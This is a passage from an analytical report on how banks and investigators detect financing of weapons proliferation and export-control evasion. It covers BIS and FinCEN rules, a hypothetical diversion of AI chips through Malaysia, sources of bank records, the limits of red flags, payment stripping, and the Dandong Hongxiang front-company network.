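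Most of the work BIS recommends is checking customers. Banks should compare new and existing customers with BIS's own lists, such as the Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain goods. They should also use trade data to find companies that have shipped high-priority goods to Russia since 2023, and in some cases check their customers' customers. Unlike a UN sanctions listing, a BIS listing doesn't oblige the bank to freeze anything or close the account. The bank should find out whether the listed customer trades in items that the regulations cover and, if so, ask the customer to certify that its controls are adequate.

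BIS doesn't expect banks to examine every payment for warning signs before it goes through. It recommends reviewing payments afterwards and acting on what they find. If a bank discovers a serious red flag in a completed payment, it may then have "knowledge" when the same customer sends the next one. BIS gives four red flags that may be enough by themselves:

- a customer refuses to provide details of the end user, the end use or the company's owners;
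- a party's name matches or resembles one on a restricted list;
- a company shares an address with certain listed parties, or uses an address that BIS has identified as a high diversion risk;
- someone changes the payment route at the last minute, so that money due from a country of concern comes from another country or company.

A bank that cannot resolve such a flag should refuse further business with the parties. One way to resolve it is to get a copy of the export licence from the customer. BIS will not confirm to a third party that a licence exists, but a bank with the application number can check its status online.

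BIS recommends screening before payment only for cross-border transactions that probably involve exports, and only against a shorter list of names. The list includes people BIS has barred from exporting, military-intelligence users in certain countries, and some companies on the Entity List, including those linked to nuclear, missile, chemical or biological programmes. The bank should check the payer and payee in the payment message and any other party it already knows of. If a name matches, the bank should hold the payment until it has established that the export is lawful.

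BIS does not expect banks to request more names just for this check. A correspondent bank that sees two unlisted companies in a payment message can therefore usually let the payment through, provided it doesn't ignore what it already knows. This limit is sensible given how many payments such banks handle, but it means a newly registered front company will normally pass.

### Reporting a suspicion to FinCEN

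American banks must also file a suspicious activity report if they have reason to suspect that someone is using the bank to facilitate a crime, including the evasion of export controls. This separate duty applies at a lower level of certainty. FinCEN and BIS drew attention to it in notices about Russia in June 2022 and May 2023, and in the November 2023 notice that introduced the key term FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT.

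Reports about Russia use a separate key term, FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS. Neither term changes the duty to file. Matthew Axelrod, who then led export enforcement at the Commerce Department, expected the newer term to lead to more investigations and additions to the Entity List (FinCEN, 2023).

FinCEN and BIS included AI chips and graphics processors among the technologies that deserve scrutiny when a description of the goods is available. Several of their red flags could apply to a company set up to buy chips. It may have almost no web presence, pay far above the market price, or order equipment unrelated to its stated business. A trading or logistics company may appear as the final recipient. The two agencies acknowledge that no single red flag proves anything, and many honest companies in Singapore or Dubai would show one or two.

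Filing a report can also create an obligation for the bank. BIS may then give the bank further information that establishes "knowledge" of a violation, after which the bank must make sure it doesn't finance such exports again, if necessary by dropping the customer. SCOPE's bank had no such information in 2002.

Reporting may carry risk for the bank too. Paul, Weiss advises banks that file such a report to consider whether they should have known of the violation when they processed the payment and, if so, whether to disclose their own conduct to BIS. BIS treats failure to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor.

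### Britain and Switzerland

Neither British nor Swiss export-control law requires banks to report a suspected violation. British sanctions law partly fills this gap. Since 10 October 2024, British banks have had to tell the government as soon as practicable if they know, or have reasonable cause to suspect, that someone has breached any British trade sanctions. The bank doesn't have to show that the money came from crime, and failing to report is an offence. Fazzi finds no equivalent in Switzerland, where the duty to report breaches of the trade sanctions on Russia covers only crude oil and petroleum products.

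In both countries, money-laundering law covers some of what remains. British banks must report any suspicion, which the Court of Appeal has defined as a possibility that is "more than fanciful". They may have to report conduct that was legal where it took place, if it would have carried a maximum sentence of more than 12 months in Britain. Swiss banks have to report only suspected proceeds of more serious offences, and conduct abroad counts only if it is a crime both there and in Switzerland.

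The difference could have mattered in a case from December 2024, when American prosecutors charged two people with conspiring to export American electronics to an Iranian supplier of the Revolutionary Guards. One had allegedly shipped components through his university's address in Lausanne, and in 2019 he helped set up a Swiss company that served as a front. Parts from the network later turned up in drones that attacked an American base. Switzerland banned sales of drone components to Iran only in September 2023, so a Swiss bank that became suspicious before then would first have had to work out whether the shipments broke any Swiss law.

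Money-laundering law is also poorly suited to catching purchases. It mainly covers the proceeds of crime, and the money a front company spends on components may come from an ordinary business. The seller's receipts are easier to treat as proceeds once the illegal sale has happened. Britain's newer rule on trade sanctions avoids this difficulty because a suspected breach is enough to trigger it.

### One shipment of AI accelerators

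Suppose an AI company in Shenzhen wants 400 accelerator chips that it cannot legally receive without an American licence. It sends $14 million to a trading firm in Malaysia, which orders the chips from a distributor in the United States and declares that they are for a local data centre. The firm's bank in Kuala Lumpur pays the distributor through a correspondent bank in New York. When the chips arrive in Malaysia, the firm sends them on to Shenzhen. Nobody involved is on a UN sanctions list or has any connection with a weapons programme.

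| Rule | Who must act | Does it reach this shipment? |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | Governments | No. The chips are not for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon |
| Recommendation 7 | Banks, under national law | No. Nobody in the deal is UN-listed or acting for a listed party |
| Recommendation 1 | Governments and banks | No. The risk to assess is evasion of UN sanctions |
| Recommendation 16 | Banks that handle the payment | Yes, but only to ensure that the message identifies payer and payee |
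| General Prohibition 10 | Anyone, anywhere, under US law | Yes, if the bank knows of the violation or a high probability of it |
| Suspicious activity reports | American institutions | Yes, if the bank has reason to suspect evasion |

The New York correspondent would screen the Malaysian firm and the distributor and find no match. It might notice that the firm was a new trading company in a transhipment country, and a reference to "GPU servers" in the message would strengthen the case for a report. But real data centres in Malaysia buy the same equipment, so the payment would probably go through. If BIS later learned where the chips had gone and told the bank, the bank would have to refuse to finance any more diverted chips for that firm.

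The Kuala Lumpur bank's obligations are less clear. Under American law, General Prohibition 10 applies to it. Its duties at home depend on whether the diversion breaks Malaysian law. Even if Malaysia's export controls don't cover the chips, lying to the distributor about the customer might count as fraud, which would give the bank a reason to report.

Which rules apply depends on the buyer. If the Shenzhen company were acting for a UN-listed North Korean firm, Recommendation 7 would require the banks in all three countries to freeze the money, whatever the goods were. If the buyer were an unlisted laboratory working on nuclear weapons, Recommendation 7 still wouldn't apply, but a separate American rule forbids US banks from knowingly supporting certain weapons programmes, wherever the goods come from.

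The bank in Shenzhen may know the most about the real buyer, because it holds the AI company's account, but it has the least reason to intervene. The Security Council has not restricted the sale of AI chips to China. The convention against organised crime requires a state to treat an act abroad as a source of laundered money only if the act is a crime both where it took place and in that state. Exporting the chips without a licence is a crime in the United States, but a state that rejects American controls has no matching offence. Its banks therefore have no crime to report and no duty under domestic law to stop the payment.

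The United States still asserts that General Prohibition 10 binds the Shenzhen bank. It has leverage to enforce the rule if the bank needs dollar accounts in New York or has an American branch, and a large international bank might turn the customer away for that reason. A regional bank that sends the first transfer to Malaysia in yuan has much less to lose, and American institutions might not see that transfer.

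## Getting bank records and finding a first lead

An American investigator who wanted the Shenzhen bank's record of its transfer to Malaysia would need China's help and probably wouldn't get it. The record of the second payment, from Kuala Lumpur to the American distributor, is much easier to get because a bank in New York handled the payment. How much investigators can see of a network depends on which banks it used and how they came to suspect it, since most legal ways of getting records require a name.

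The Arms Control Association's *Financial Interdictions to Curb Proliferation* quotes Henry Paulson, then US Treasury Secretary, as saying in 2007 that a phone call is lost unless someone captures it, whereas "the financial system produces records that tend to survive". Paulson also thought that the identifying details in those records were reliable, which is too optimistic. Tahir's uncle reportedly used a fictitious name to open the Dubai account that Khan could draw on. But an account in a false name can still provide a lead, because its transfers are real and involve another party.

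### Where the records come from

| Source | What it contains | How fast it arrives | Who may use it, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports | Parties, accounts, amounts and the bank's written explanation | Normally within 30 days of the bank detecting the facts, or 60 if it has no suspect | FinCEN, law enforcement and bank supervisors, for leads. The reports are confidential, so prosecutors obtain the underlying records separately |
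| Government requests to banks | Whether a bank has an account or a recent transaction for a named party | About two weeks | Law-enforcement agencies, through FinCEN, in cases of terrorism or significant money laundering |
| Subpoenas to correspondent banks | Complete payment messages and account records | Weeks or months, longer if the bank goes to court | Prosecutors and agencies with subpoena powers, as evidence |
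| Exchanges between financial intelligence units | Another country's reports, account details and company data | Days to months | The unit that receives them, for leads. It needs the sender's consent to pass them on |
| SWIFT data under the US-EU agreement | Payment messages from many banks | Quickly, once the US Treasury holds the data | The US Treasury, against terrorism only |
| Seized or leaked files | Contracts, invoices, emails and ledgers | Often years after the deal | Police and prosecutors, as evidence if the seizure was lawful. Anyone may follow up a published leak |
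| Intelligence collection | Intercepted messages, informants' accounts, sometimes payment data | Sometimes before the goods ship | Intelligence agencies, to find leads and stop shipments; seldom in court |

Investigators receive only the first of these without asking. The request to banks uses section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which lets an agency send a name through FinCEN to thousands of American financial institutions at once. A bank that finds a match reports only that it has one, and the agency then needs a subpoena to get the statements. The agency can use this route for a weapons purchase only if the purchase qualifies as money laundering. It often does, because American law treats sending money into the country to promote an illegal export as laundering.

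Section 314(b) lets banks share information with one another about suspected laundering. This could expose a front company that has split a deal between two banks, if one of them is suspicious enough to ask the other.

*The Financing of Nuclear and Other Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation* (Brewer, 2018) lists both sections among the American tools. Jonathan Brewer, a former British diplomat who served as the financial expert on the UN's panel on Iran, wrote the study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Of the countries FATF had evaluated by then, he considered only the United States to have robust rules requiring banks and companies to identify and impede proliferation financing.

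The U.S. Treasury and Justice Department can also subpoena records from a foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States, and a bank that refuses can lose the account. In 2019 an American appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks for refusing to hand over records on a Hong Kong company that prosecutors suspected of acting for North Korea. This pressure works on a bank that needs dollars, but it is slow, and it warns the bank that investigators are interested in its customer.

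Exchanges between financial intelligence units are more discreet. Many countries' units belong to the Egmont Group, which gives them a channel for requesting information from each other. But the country that supplied the information may restrict how others use it, and some governments told FATF that these restrictions prevented them from acting quickly. Countries also have different rules on what evidence a court can accept, so a prosecutor may have to ask for the same bank statement again through a formal legal request.

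### SWIFT data and the terrorism limit

Investigators could in principle follow a front company from one bank to the next by searching SWIFT's own records. The US Treasury began to subpoena SWIFT data after September 2001. Since August 2010, an agreement between the United States and the European Union has set the terms on which the Treasury receives messages stored in Europe.

The agreement allows the Treasury to search the data only to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute terrorism and its financing. Before each search, an analyst must have information that connects the subject to terrorism, and the agreement forbids data mining. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks that the American requests meet the terms. Authorities that receive information from a search may likewise use it only against terrorism.

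An analyst who suspects a Malaysian trading firm of buying vacuum pumps for an enrichment plant therefore cannot search this data for the firm's name. Iran's Revolutionary Guards may be a borderline case, because they buy missile parts and the United States also lists them as a terrorist organisation. But the agreement defines terrorism by acts such as using violence to intimidate a population, and buying machine tools doesn't obviously fit.

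Investigators can still get the same SWIFT messages from the banks that sent or received them, but they have to know which banks to ask and can only ask one at a time.

### Smaller transfers stay outside the rules

In the United States, financial institutions must record who sent and received any transfer of $3,000 or more. In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering that threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad. FinCEN proposed the same cut for the "travel rule", which requires each institution to pass the customer's details on to the next. It argued that criminals were increasingly moving illicit money in small amounts, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *美國FinCEN與聯準會撤回加密貨幣旅行規則提案 250美元門檻喊卡* (2026).

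The agencies withdrew both proposals in November 2026. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that they had received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some critics feared that costs would rise for small institutions and that people sending money home would turn to channels with less oversight. Others wanted a higher threshold because inflation has eroded the current one since it was set in 1995. The agencies attributed the withdrawal to changes in cryptocurrency markets and the law since 2020. Any similar plan would have to go through public comment again.

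The withdrawal also dropped wording that would have explicitly applied both rules to cryptocurrency. A month earlier, FinCEN (2026) had withdrawn two other cryptocurrency proposals. One would have required records of certain transactions with wallets that customers hold themselves, and the other concerned "mixing" services, which pool coins to obscure where they came from.

The withdrawal matters little for equipment purchases, which are far above either threshold. A lower threshold would have helped more with a network's small expenses, such as a courier's bill, an agent's fee or the registration of a shell company. These payments can connect firms that otherwise appear unrelated. FATF's 2025 study mentions small, frequent transactions among the methods that make these cases hard to investigate. Banks often record the names on small transfers anyway, but these two rules don't require it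 below $3,000.

### Matching names against lists

Bank software compares the names in a payment message with sanctions and export-control lists, usually before the payment goes out. It has to allow for different spellings, because a Korean or Persian name can be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet. But looser matching produces more false alarms, which bank staff clear by comparing birth dates, passport numbers and aliases. Several countries told FATF they had trouble with false matches and with keyword searches that returned irrelevant results.

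A company can avoid a name match by registering under a new name, but its address and telephone number may change less often. Brewer counts details that resemble a listed party's among the strongest signs of proliferation financing. Matching addresses also picks up innocent firms, because an agent who sets up companies may register hundreds of them at one office.

Sanctions lists can lead investigators to people who aren't on them. In 2006, Robert Werner, who then ran the US Treasury's sanctions office, told Congress that designated companies were "a starting point" for unravelling the networks that support them. When a bank learns that a company has been designated, it can search its old payments for everyone who traded with that company.

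In one case, two French companies bought American electronic components and resold them through other firms to a US-sanctioned company in Russia. France's financial intelligence unit, Tracfin, issued a "call for vigilance" to banks about the companies and their owner, and the banks responded with suspicious transaction reports. Tracfin also drew attention to the owner's wife. She had become manager of one of the companies less than a month before the United States sanctioned him, so a bank that checked only the manager's name would have found no match.

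Name matching fails when nobody has yet identified the company. RUSI gives the example of Tioseal, a Turkish company that the United States designated in October 2024 for exporting semiconductor devices to a Russian importer. Before then, a bank searching the American sanctions list for Tioseal would have found nothing.

### Monitoring for red flags

To find companies that nobody has listed, a bank can look at how its customers behave. Software compares each account with its own history or with similar customers' accounts and sends anything unusual to an analyst. For example, RUSI suggests looking at new companies with unusually high revenues, especially if they trade with regions where sanctions evasion is common.

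Money launderers can often be spotted by deposits that are out of proportion to their known wealth. Brewer (2017) points out in *Typologies of Financing of Proliferation of WMD* that payments for weapons components look like ordinary trade, so the red flags are weaker. In the CNAS study, he graded about 30 red flags, most of which also have ordinary explanations, by how strongly they indicate proliferation financing.

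| Type | Red flag | Brewer's grade | Innocent businesses that also show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Deals in goods that don't fit its stated business | High | A company entering a new market |
| Customer | Is a small trader or broker | Moderate | Most export agents |
| Customer | Looks like a front or shell company | Moderate | A start-up or a holding company |
| Payer | Pays cash for industrial goods | High | A workshop in a country where few firms use banks |
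| Payer | Buys industrial goods from a personal account | Moderate | A sole trader |
| Payer | Isn't named in the letter of credit | Weak | A parent company that pays its subsidiaries' bills |
| Route | A party is in a country known for diversion | High | A regional distributor in Dubai or Singapore |
| Route | Advanced equipment goes to a country with little technology | High | A hospital, mine or oilfield |
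| Route | The goods or the money take a roundabout route | Moderate | A carrier that combines cargoes, or a multinational that pays centrally |
| Document | No end user appears | High | A wholesaler buying for stock |
| Document | The description of the goods is vague | Moderate | A clerk who writes "parts" to save time |
| Document | The declared value is obviously too low | Weak | A seller of used equipment |

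Illicit payments are hard to find because they are so rare. Suppose a bank handles a million trade payments a year and 20 of them are for a weapons programme. A red flag that appears in 80% of the illicit payments and only 2% of the others would pick out 16 of the 20, but also about 20,000 legitimate payments. An analyst would have to examine about 1,250 payments to find each illicit one.

Requiring two such flags together would improve the odds to about one in 32 if the flags were independent, but they usually aren't. A small trading company in Dubai is likely to be a broker, sell to other countries and buy for stock, so three of the flags in the table may all reflect the same ordinary business.

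Documents are also becoming less useful as a source of red flags. Most of FATF's 2008 cases involved letters of credit, but only a small minority of the cases Brewer later studied did, and none of those on North Korea. He thinks proliferators may be avoiding letters of credit, although trade in general has moved away from them and the data may be incomplete.

### Starting from a tip

Investigators can also start with a shipment or a person and then look for the payments. In 2013 Spanish authorities intercepted corrosion-resistant valves on their way to an oilfield-services company in the United Arab Emirates. According to CNAS (2018), they then found a plan to divert the valves to Iran, possibly for its nuclear programme. In 2020 Indian customs officers seized a ship carrying misdeclared autoclaves to Pakistan. The bill of lading connected the importer to the National Development Complex,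 which works on long-range ballistic missiles.

A tip can reveal a scheme that doesn't show up in the paperwork. MKS Instruments, an American manufacturer, applied for a licence and shipped pressure transducers to its own subsidiary in China, believing they would be used there. The company was the victim of a scheme involving a co-opted employee, as Kassenova (2020) described in testimony to Congress. A bank would have seen a licensed sale between two parts of the same company, and almost nothing in Brewer's list would have flagged the payment. Anyone who knew about the employee could have found it quickly.

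Once investigators have a name, the search is fairly mechanical. For example, customs officers might learn that a trading company in Singapore has ordered restricted pumps from a manufacturer in Ohio.

1. FinCEN searches its existing suspicious activity reports for the company, its directors, its address and its telephone number.
2. The manufacturer's payment records identify the bank that sent the money and the correspondent that passed it on.
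3. Investigators subpoena the correspondent for every payment to or from the company, which may reveal other suppliers.
4. FinCEN asks its counterpart in Singapore who owns the company and who funded its account.
5. Investigators repeat the search for each new name that looks relevant.

A trading company may have hundreds of suppliers and customers, most of them innocent, and each of those may have hundreds more. Investigators usually have to narrow them down with export data or another tip.

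### What the evidence shows about how cases begin

Published studies don't settle which method finds the most cases. The largest collection of case studies comes from Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London. *Final report* (Brewer, 2017) describes the group's 60 case studies on North Korea, Iran, Syria, Pakistan and India, which draw on court records, UN panels, the media, governments and financial institutions. The report summarises how the networks operated but doesn't tally how investigators first noticed them.

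The graded red flags are based on the collection, which contains only known illicit cases. It can show that a feature is common in those cases but not how common it is in honest trade, so a "high" grade doesn't mean that most payments with the feature are illicit.

Brewer's CNAS study cites UN data suggesting that perhaps 10% of shipments to Iran's nuclear and missile programmes included goods on international control lists. The rest were largely standard industrial items, so even a bank that knew the contents of every shipment and checked them against the lists would have missed most of the trade. Brewer also found very little evidence that banks, apart from possibly a few large international ones, had built proliferation red flags into their checks. Banks may therefore have detected little partly because few of them were looking in 2018.

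He adds that several networks kept operating after the authorities knew about them, so finding the first lead was evidently not the only obstacle in those cases.

According to FATF's 2025 study, countries rely heavily on bank reports and list matches to detect proliferation financing and sanctions evasion and to start investigations. But nearly a third of countries did not mention bank reports as a way to detect proliferation financing, possibly because many don't treat it as a crime. Many countries also said that customs authorities and cross-border intelligence were pivotal. FATF says these investigations depend more on intelligence about export-control and sanctions violations than ordinary money-laundering cases do.

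When FATF asked the private sector for good practices, 67% of respondents cited transaction monitoring and 50% cited sanctions screening. Those figures measure what companies think works, or what they already do, rather than how many cases either method found.

In several of FATF's examples, the bank reports came after a tip or added to one. In the French case, banks responded to names from Tracfin. In a Canadian case from 2017, the police told the country's financial intelligence unit, FINTRAC, that they suspected an electronics company of shipping controlled integrated circuits. FINTRAC had reports showing transfers from people and companies with Russian addresses, and others in which the sender's country didn't match the listed address. Its disclosures gave the police subjects they hadn't known about and led to a new investigation.

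Questions from a bank can also lead a company to change its business. Toll Holdings, an Australian freight company, was involved in nearly 3,000 payments that passed through American institutions and benefited sanctioned parties or people in sanctioned countries. After a bank raised concerns, Toll decided in June 2016 to stop all business with countries under US sanctions, but it didn't put in place the controls needed to enforce that decision. A pattern of thousands of payments is much easier to notice than a single purchase by a new front company.

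The best evidence that red flags work comes from the export controls on Russia. In June 2022 FinCEN and BIS gave banks a list of goods and warning signs to look for. FinCEN's 2023 analysis covered about 330 reports of suspected evasion, filed over about a year and involving close to $1 billion in transactions. These were unconfirmed suspicions, and the total doesn't show how many led to a case. Still, banks can evidently recognise such payments when the authorities describe what to look for.

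They have done less well outside Russia. According to FATF, American institutions have filed more reports with the Russia key term than with the global one introduced in November 2023, mainly because the restrictions on Russia are broader and violations are easier to spot in a payment. If a government bans exports of most advanced goods to Russia, a new electronics customer with Russian connections is already suspicious. A forbidden sale is much harder to recognise when most buyers in the region may lawfully buy the same product.

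A tip about goods or people seems the most reliable way to find a one-off purchase by an unknown front company. Bank monitoring works better for repeated trade with a heavily sanctioned country, and list matching works better for companies that are careless or newly designated. These conclusions are tentative because governments choose which cases to publish, and an agency that started with a bank's report may prefer not to reveal it.

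### How the records fail

Banks sometimes deliberately remove evidence from payment records. From 1998 to 2005, some foreign branches of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO altered the names of Iranian and Libyan entities in payment messages, or deleted references to the two countries, before sending the payments to branches in the United States. Staff there could screen every message correctly and still miss these payments. This practice, called stripping, affected letters of credit and dollar cheques as well as wire transfers. Those years overlap with Libya's purchases from Khan, so a search of New York records for Libyan names could have missed stripped payments.

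Stripping leaves traces mostly at the bank that did it, where the customer's original instruction includes a name that the forwarded message lacks. A correspondent bank may notice that a payment it just rejected has come back for the same amount with a detail missing, or that a message lists a bank as the payer in what looks like a commercial purchase. Until late 2009, banks could also legitimately send the correspondent a separate "cover" message that moved the money without naming the customers. SWIFT then introduced a cover message format that includes their names.

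ABN AMRO forfeited $500 million for this practice in 2010, Credit Suisse was fined $536 million in 2009, and Lloyds TSB settled for $350 million. The US Treasury offers smaller penalties to banks that disclose violations and cooperate, and the Arms Control Association notes that this gives investigators data on more proliferators. Investigators can therefore recover some of the missing names years later.

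More often, the bank never had the information. ICC India explains that even a letter of credit rarely shows a bank the whole chain of transactions. The sign of this problem is a suspicious activity report that gives a detailed account of the money but only a guess at what it bought. Investigators then have to go to the seller or customs to find out, which is another reason cases that start with the goods tend to move faster.

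Reports can also arrive too late to stop a shipment. The 30 days start when the bank detects the suspicious facts, not when it makes the payment. If software flags a January payment in February and an analyst takes until March to conclude that it is suspicious, the report may reach FinCEN in April, long after the pumps have left. BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists obtained more than 2,100 leaked reports for their 2020 FinCEN Files investigation. In half of them, more than five months had passed between the start of the suspicious activity and the filing. The leak wasn't a representative sample, and some reports covered long series of payments. Still, a report filed that late is more useful for mapping a network than for stopping a shipment.

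Banks have good reason to report too much. A bank with inadequate controls risks a large penalty, such as Bank of America's $1.2 billion fine (Meizlish, 2026, *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine*), while an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018. Among those that kept track, a median of about 4% of reports led law enforcement to contact the bank. The true share of useful reports is probably higher, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank and the institute wants lighter rules.

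Defensive reports tend to have standard wording, list several red flags and give no clear reason for suspecting the customer more than similar ones. Banks seldom learn which reports helped, and companies in several sectors complained to FATF about the lack of feedback. Brewer recommends labelling reports that concern proliferation financing, so that the authorities can find them and decide where to put their resources. FinCEN's key terms similarly label reports that concern export controls, but a bank that reports out of caution can add the terms to weak reports too.

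## Finding who is behind a front company

A bank's report may give investigators little more than the name of an unfamiliar company. But someone had to register that company, sign the forms, pay the fees and open its bank account. Investigators use the records of those steps to find the company's owners and the other companies those owners control.

### From one name to a network

The procedure has five steps:

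1. Collect the known company's filings, which may give its directors, shareholders, company secretary, address, date of incorporation and share transfers.
2. Search company registers for other firms with the same details, and search websites, shipping databases and customs data for the same phone numbers and email addresses.
3. Use bank records to add companies that pay the same suppliers or receive money from the same account.
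4. Test each link by finding out how many unrelated companies share it, and look for evidence against it.
5. Repeat the search for each company that passes the test.

Private researchers can do most of this without bank records. For its report *In China's Shadow* (2016), C4ADS, a non-profit research group in Washington, began with 39 ships that UN experts or the news site NK News had connected to North Korea. The researchers looked up each ship's owner and managers in a maritime database. They then used company registers to find the people behind those firms, and those people's other companies and ships. The 39 ships led to a network of 147 ships, 167 people and 248 companies.

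One of the ships was the Pole Star, whose listed owner was Hong Xiang 66 (HK) Shipping. The Hong Kong register had no company with exactly that name, but it had a Hong Xiang 66 (Hong Kong) Shipping, whose sole owner was a Chinese businesswoman named Ma Xiaohong. She chaired a group of companies in Dandong, on the North Korean border. Customs data showed that the group's main trading company, Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development (DHID), had done $532 million of trade with North Korea in less than five years.

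Of the 248 companies, 160 were in Hong Kong, mainly because data was much easier to get there. A map made this way will always show more companies in places with open registers, and it may miss those in the British Virgin Islands altogether.

Linking companies through a shared company secretary can include companies that don't belong to the network. Six secretarial firms, which handle filings for clients, represented 82 of the 160 Hong Kong companies, and those 82 may have nothing else in common. Matching owners' names can also mislead. C4ADS found a ceramics company owned by someone called Ma Xiaohong, but could not confirm that she was the Ma Xiaohong it was investigating.

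Home addresses are better evidence. Sun Zhengzhe and Sun Feng, the owners of two Hong Kong companies, gave almost identical home addresses in the Chinese city of Jilin. One of the companies was already publicly known as a front for Tanchon Commercial Bank, a North Korean bank under US sanctions.

### The Dandong Hongxiang case

In August 2009 the US Treasury sanctioned Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation (KKBC), a North Korean bank, for serving Tanchon and another company linked to the arms trade. KKBC could no longer make dollar payments through American banks, and US prosecutors allege that DHID then made them on its behalf until September 2015. The UN did not list KKBC until March 2016, so a bank that checked only the UN list before then would not have found it.

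The criminal case began with a complaint against DHID, Ma and three executives, which a judge signed on 3 August 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals and China-Based Company Charged with Using Front Companies* (2016). C4ADS published its research on 19 September, a week before prosecutors made the charges public. The publication cannot have prompted the charges, because the judge had already signed the complaint, but the researchers may have shared their findings earlier. A grand jury indicted the company and the four executives in July 2019. The charges are allegations, and the prosecutors did not accuse any of the banks of wrongdoing.

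The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2016), filed in a parallel civil action to confiscate the money in 25 Chinese bank accounts, details the evidence and identifies 22 front companies that moved dollars through the United States. Thirteen were in Hong Kong, four in the British Virgin Islands, two in the Seychelles, and one each in England, Wales and Anguilla. *Risky Business* (Thompson, 2017), a later C4ADS study, puts the whole network at 43 companies.

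The complaint contains an example of nearly every kind of link:

| Link | Example from the complaint | Possible innocent explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Ma, her executives, other employees or her relatives ran most of the 22 companies | A namesake, or a professional who lends his name to many firms | Compare identity numbers, birth dates and home addresses |
| Address | Eleven of the 13 Hong Kong companies used the same room | An agent's office | Count the other companies there, and visit |
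| Email address | A bank sent the Anguilla company's payment confirmations to DHID's financial manager | An outside bookkeeper with many clients | Find out who employs the recipient |
| Date | Three Hong Kong companies date from 8 May 2013 | An agent who registers companies in batches | Find out who ordered them |
| Counterparty | The English and Welsh companies paid the same fertiliser supplier within days of each other | A supplier with many customers | Match the payments to a contract and a shipment |
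| Bank account | DHID made 38 payments, totalling $40.5 million, to a company called Fanwell | Ordinary trade between two firms | Compare the dates and amounts with Fanwell's own payments |

Some of these links are weak. The Welsh company's address in Cardiff was a walk-up apartment where thousands of other companies were registered. The companies in the British Virgin Islands shared an address with a front for another North Korean bank, but this would be weak evidence of a connection if the address belonged to a registration agent with many clients.

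Incorporation dates can also hide a link between companies. On a single day in July 2011, DHID's general manager, Zhou Jianshu, bought four offshore companies through a Panamanian law firm for about $1,100 each. They were shelf companies incorporated on four different dates, so a search of the registers for companies formed together would have missed them. His emails with the law firm revealed the purchase. In those emails, the firm also warned that banks would not open accounts for companies with North Korean shareholders.

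Registration data could show that DHID controlled these companies, but not that they were making payments on KKBC's behalf. C4ADS had already identified Fanwell and another of the 22 companies as Zhou's, but it had no records of their dealings with the bank. The prosecutors had emails, contracts and bank statements. In a December 2009 contract, KKBC's Dandong office agreed to pay DHID $6.85 million, and DHID was to use about $5.9 million of that to pay a Canadian company for sugar. DHID appears in the contract as "the agent of the North Korean party".

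A fertiliser purchase shows how investigators followed the payments:

1. In September 2009 Zhou asked a North Korean trading company to pay $7.2 million for a shipment of urea.
2. KKBC's Dandong office paid DHID the full amount in October and November.
3. Between 4 December and 6 January, the Welsh company, Blue Sea, and the English one, Carbuncle, paid a supplier in Singapore $3.49 million in seven instalments. At least five of these went through American banks.
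4. During roughly the same weeks, DHID sent Blue Sea $3.46 million.

The last two totals are almost equal, but Blue Sea made only $2.24 million of the payments to the supplier. The records therefore support the claim that DHID funded Blue Sea, but they don't show where Carbuncle got its $1.25 million. The emails about KKBC's payment are better evidence of who was ultimately paying.

An American correspondent bank would have seen only a British company paying a fertiliser dealer in Singapore. The goods were harmless, and the alleged crime was paying for them on behalf of a sanctioned bank.

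DHID and KKBC also kept matching records of what they owed each other, so they could settle some debts without sending dollars through New York. KKBC statements covering about eleven weeks of 2015 show $11.1 million going to DHID, three-quarters of it in cash. The prosecutors found these statements because DHID's employees had kept copies.

A correspondent bank could have seen one sign, the growth in DHID's own dollar transactions. Those through Standard Chartered rose from $1.3 million in the three years before KKBC's designation to about $110 million afterwards. The complaint gives the later period as 2009 to 2015, while the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019) gives it as 2011 to 2014. The growth was steep over either period, but a successful exporter might also grow quickly.

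In China, DHID did little to hide its connection with KKBC, a North Korean bank. In July 2010 the city of Dandong publicised press reports of a pilot scheme in which the two would settle trade in Chinese currency. A compliance officer in New York who knew that Blue Sea belonged to DHID might therefore have found KKBC with a web search in Chinese, but connecting Blue Sea to DHID was harder.

### How much each link is worth

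Investigators can combine several links by using odds. If about one in a thousand trading companies of a certain kind belongs to a network, the odds that any one of them belongs are about 1 to 1,000. Each link multiplies those odds by how many times more common it is among the network's companies than among others. For example, if 30% of the network's companies use a particular agent's address and 10% of unrelated companies do, a shared address multiplies the odds by 3.

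| Evidence | Multiply by | Odds that the company belongs |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 1,000 |
| Shares an agent's address | 3 | 3 to 1,000 |
| Shares counterparties | 20 | 60 to 1,000 |
| Shares a director | 30 | 1,800 to 1,000 |

The resulting odds are 1.8 to 1, or a probability of 64%. These figures are illustrative, and the true probability would be lower because the links, like red flags, are rarely independent. Someone who runs two companies will often use the same suppliers for both, so investigators who already know about the shared director might give the shared counterparties a multiplier of 4 instead of 20, which lowers the probability to 26%. If the agent supplied the director as a stand-in, he adds little evidence beyond the shared address. With a multiplier of 2 for him and 20 for the counterparties, the probability is 11%.

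Evidence can also count against a link. A company with its own staff, a long history and hundreds of unrelated customers should get a multiplier below 1.

The starting odds matter just as much. Thompson found that only 5,233 Chinese companies traded with North Korea between 2013 and 2016. If 1% of them worked for illicit networks, the starting odds would be about 1 to 100, and the three multipliers in the table would give a probability of about 95%. Narrowing the search with customs data can therefore raise the probability as much as finding another link.

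A 64% probability would be a good reason to ask for bank records but a poor reason to freeze an account, since more than a third of such companies would be innocent. The records may then settle the question. Fanwell received $40.5 million from DHID and had a director who was DHID's general manager, which is much stronger evidence than any shared address.

### What ownership registers contain

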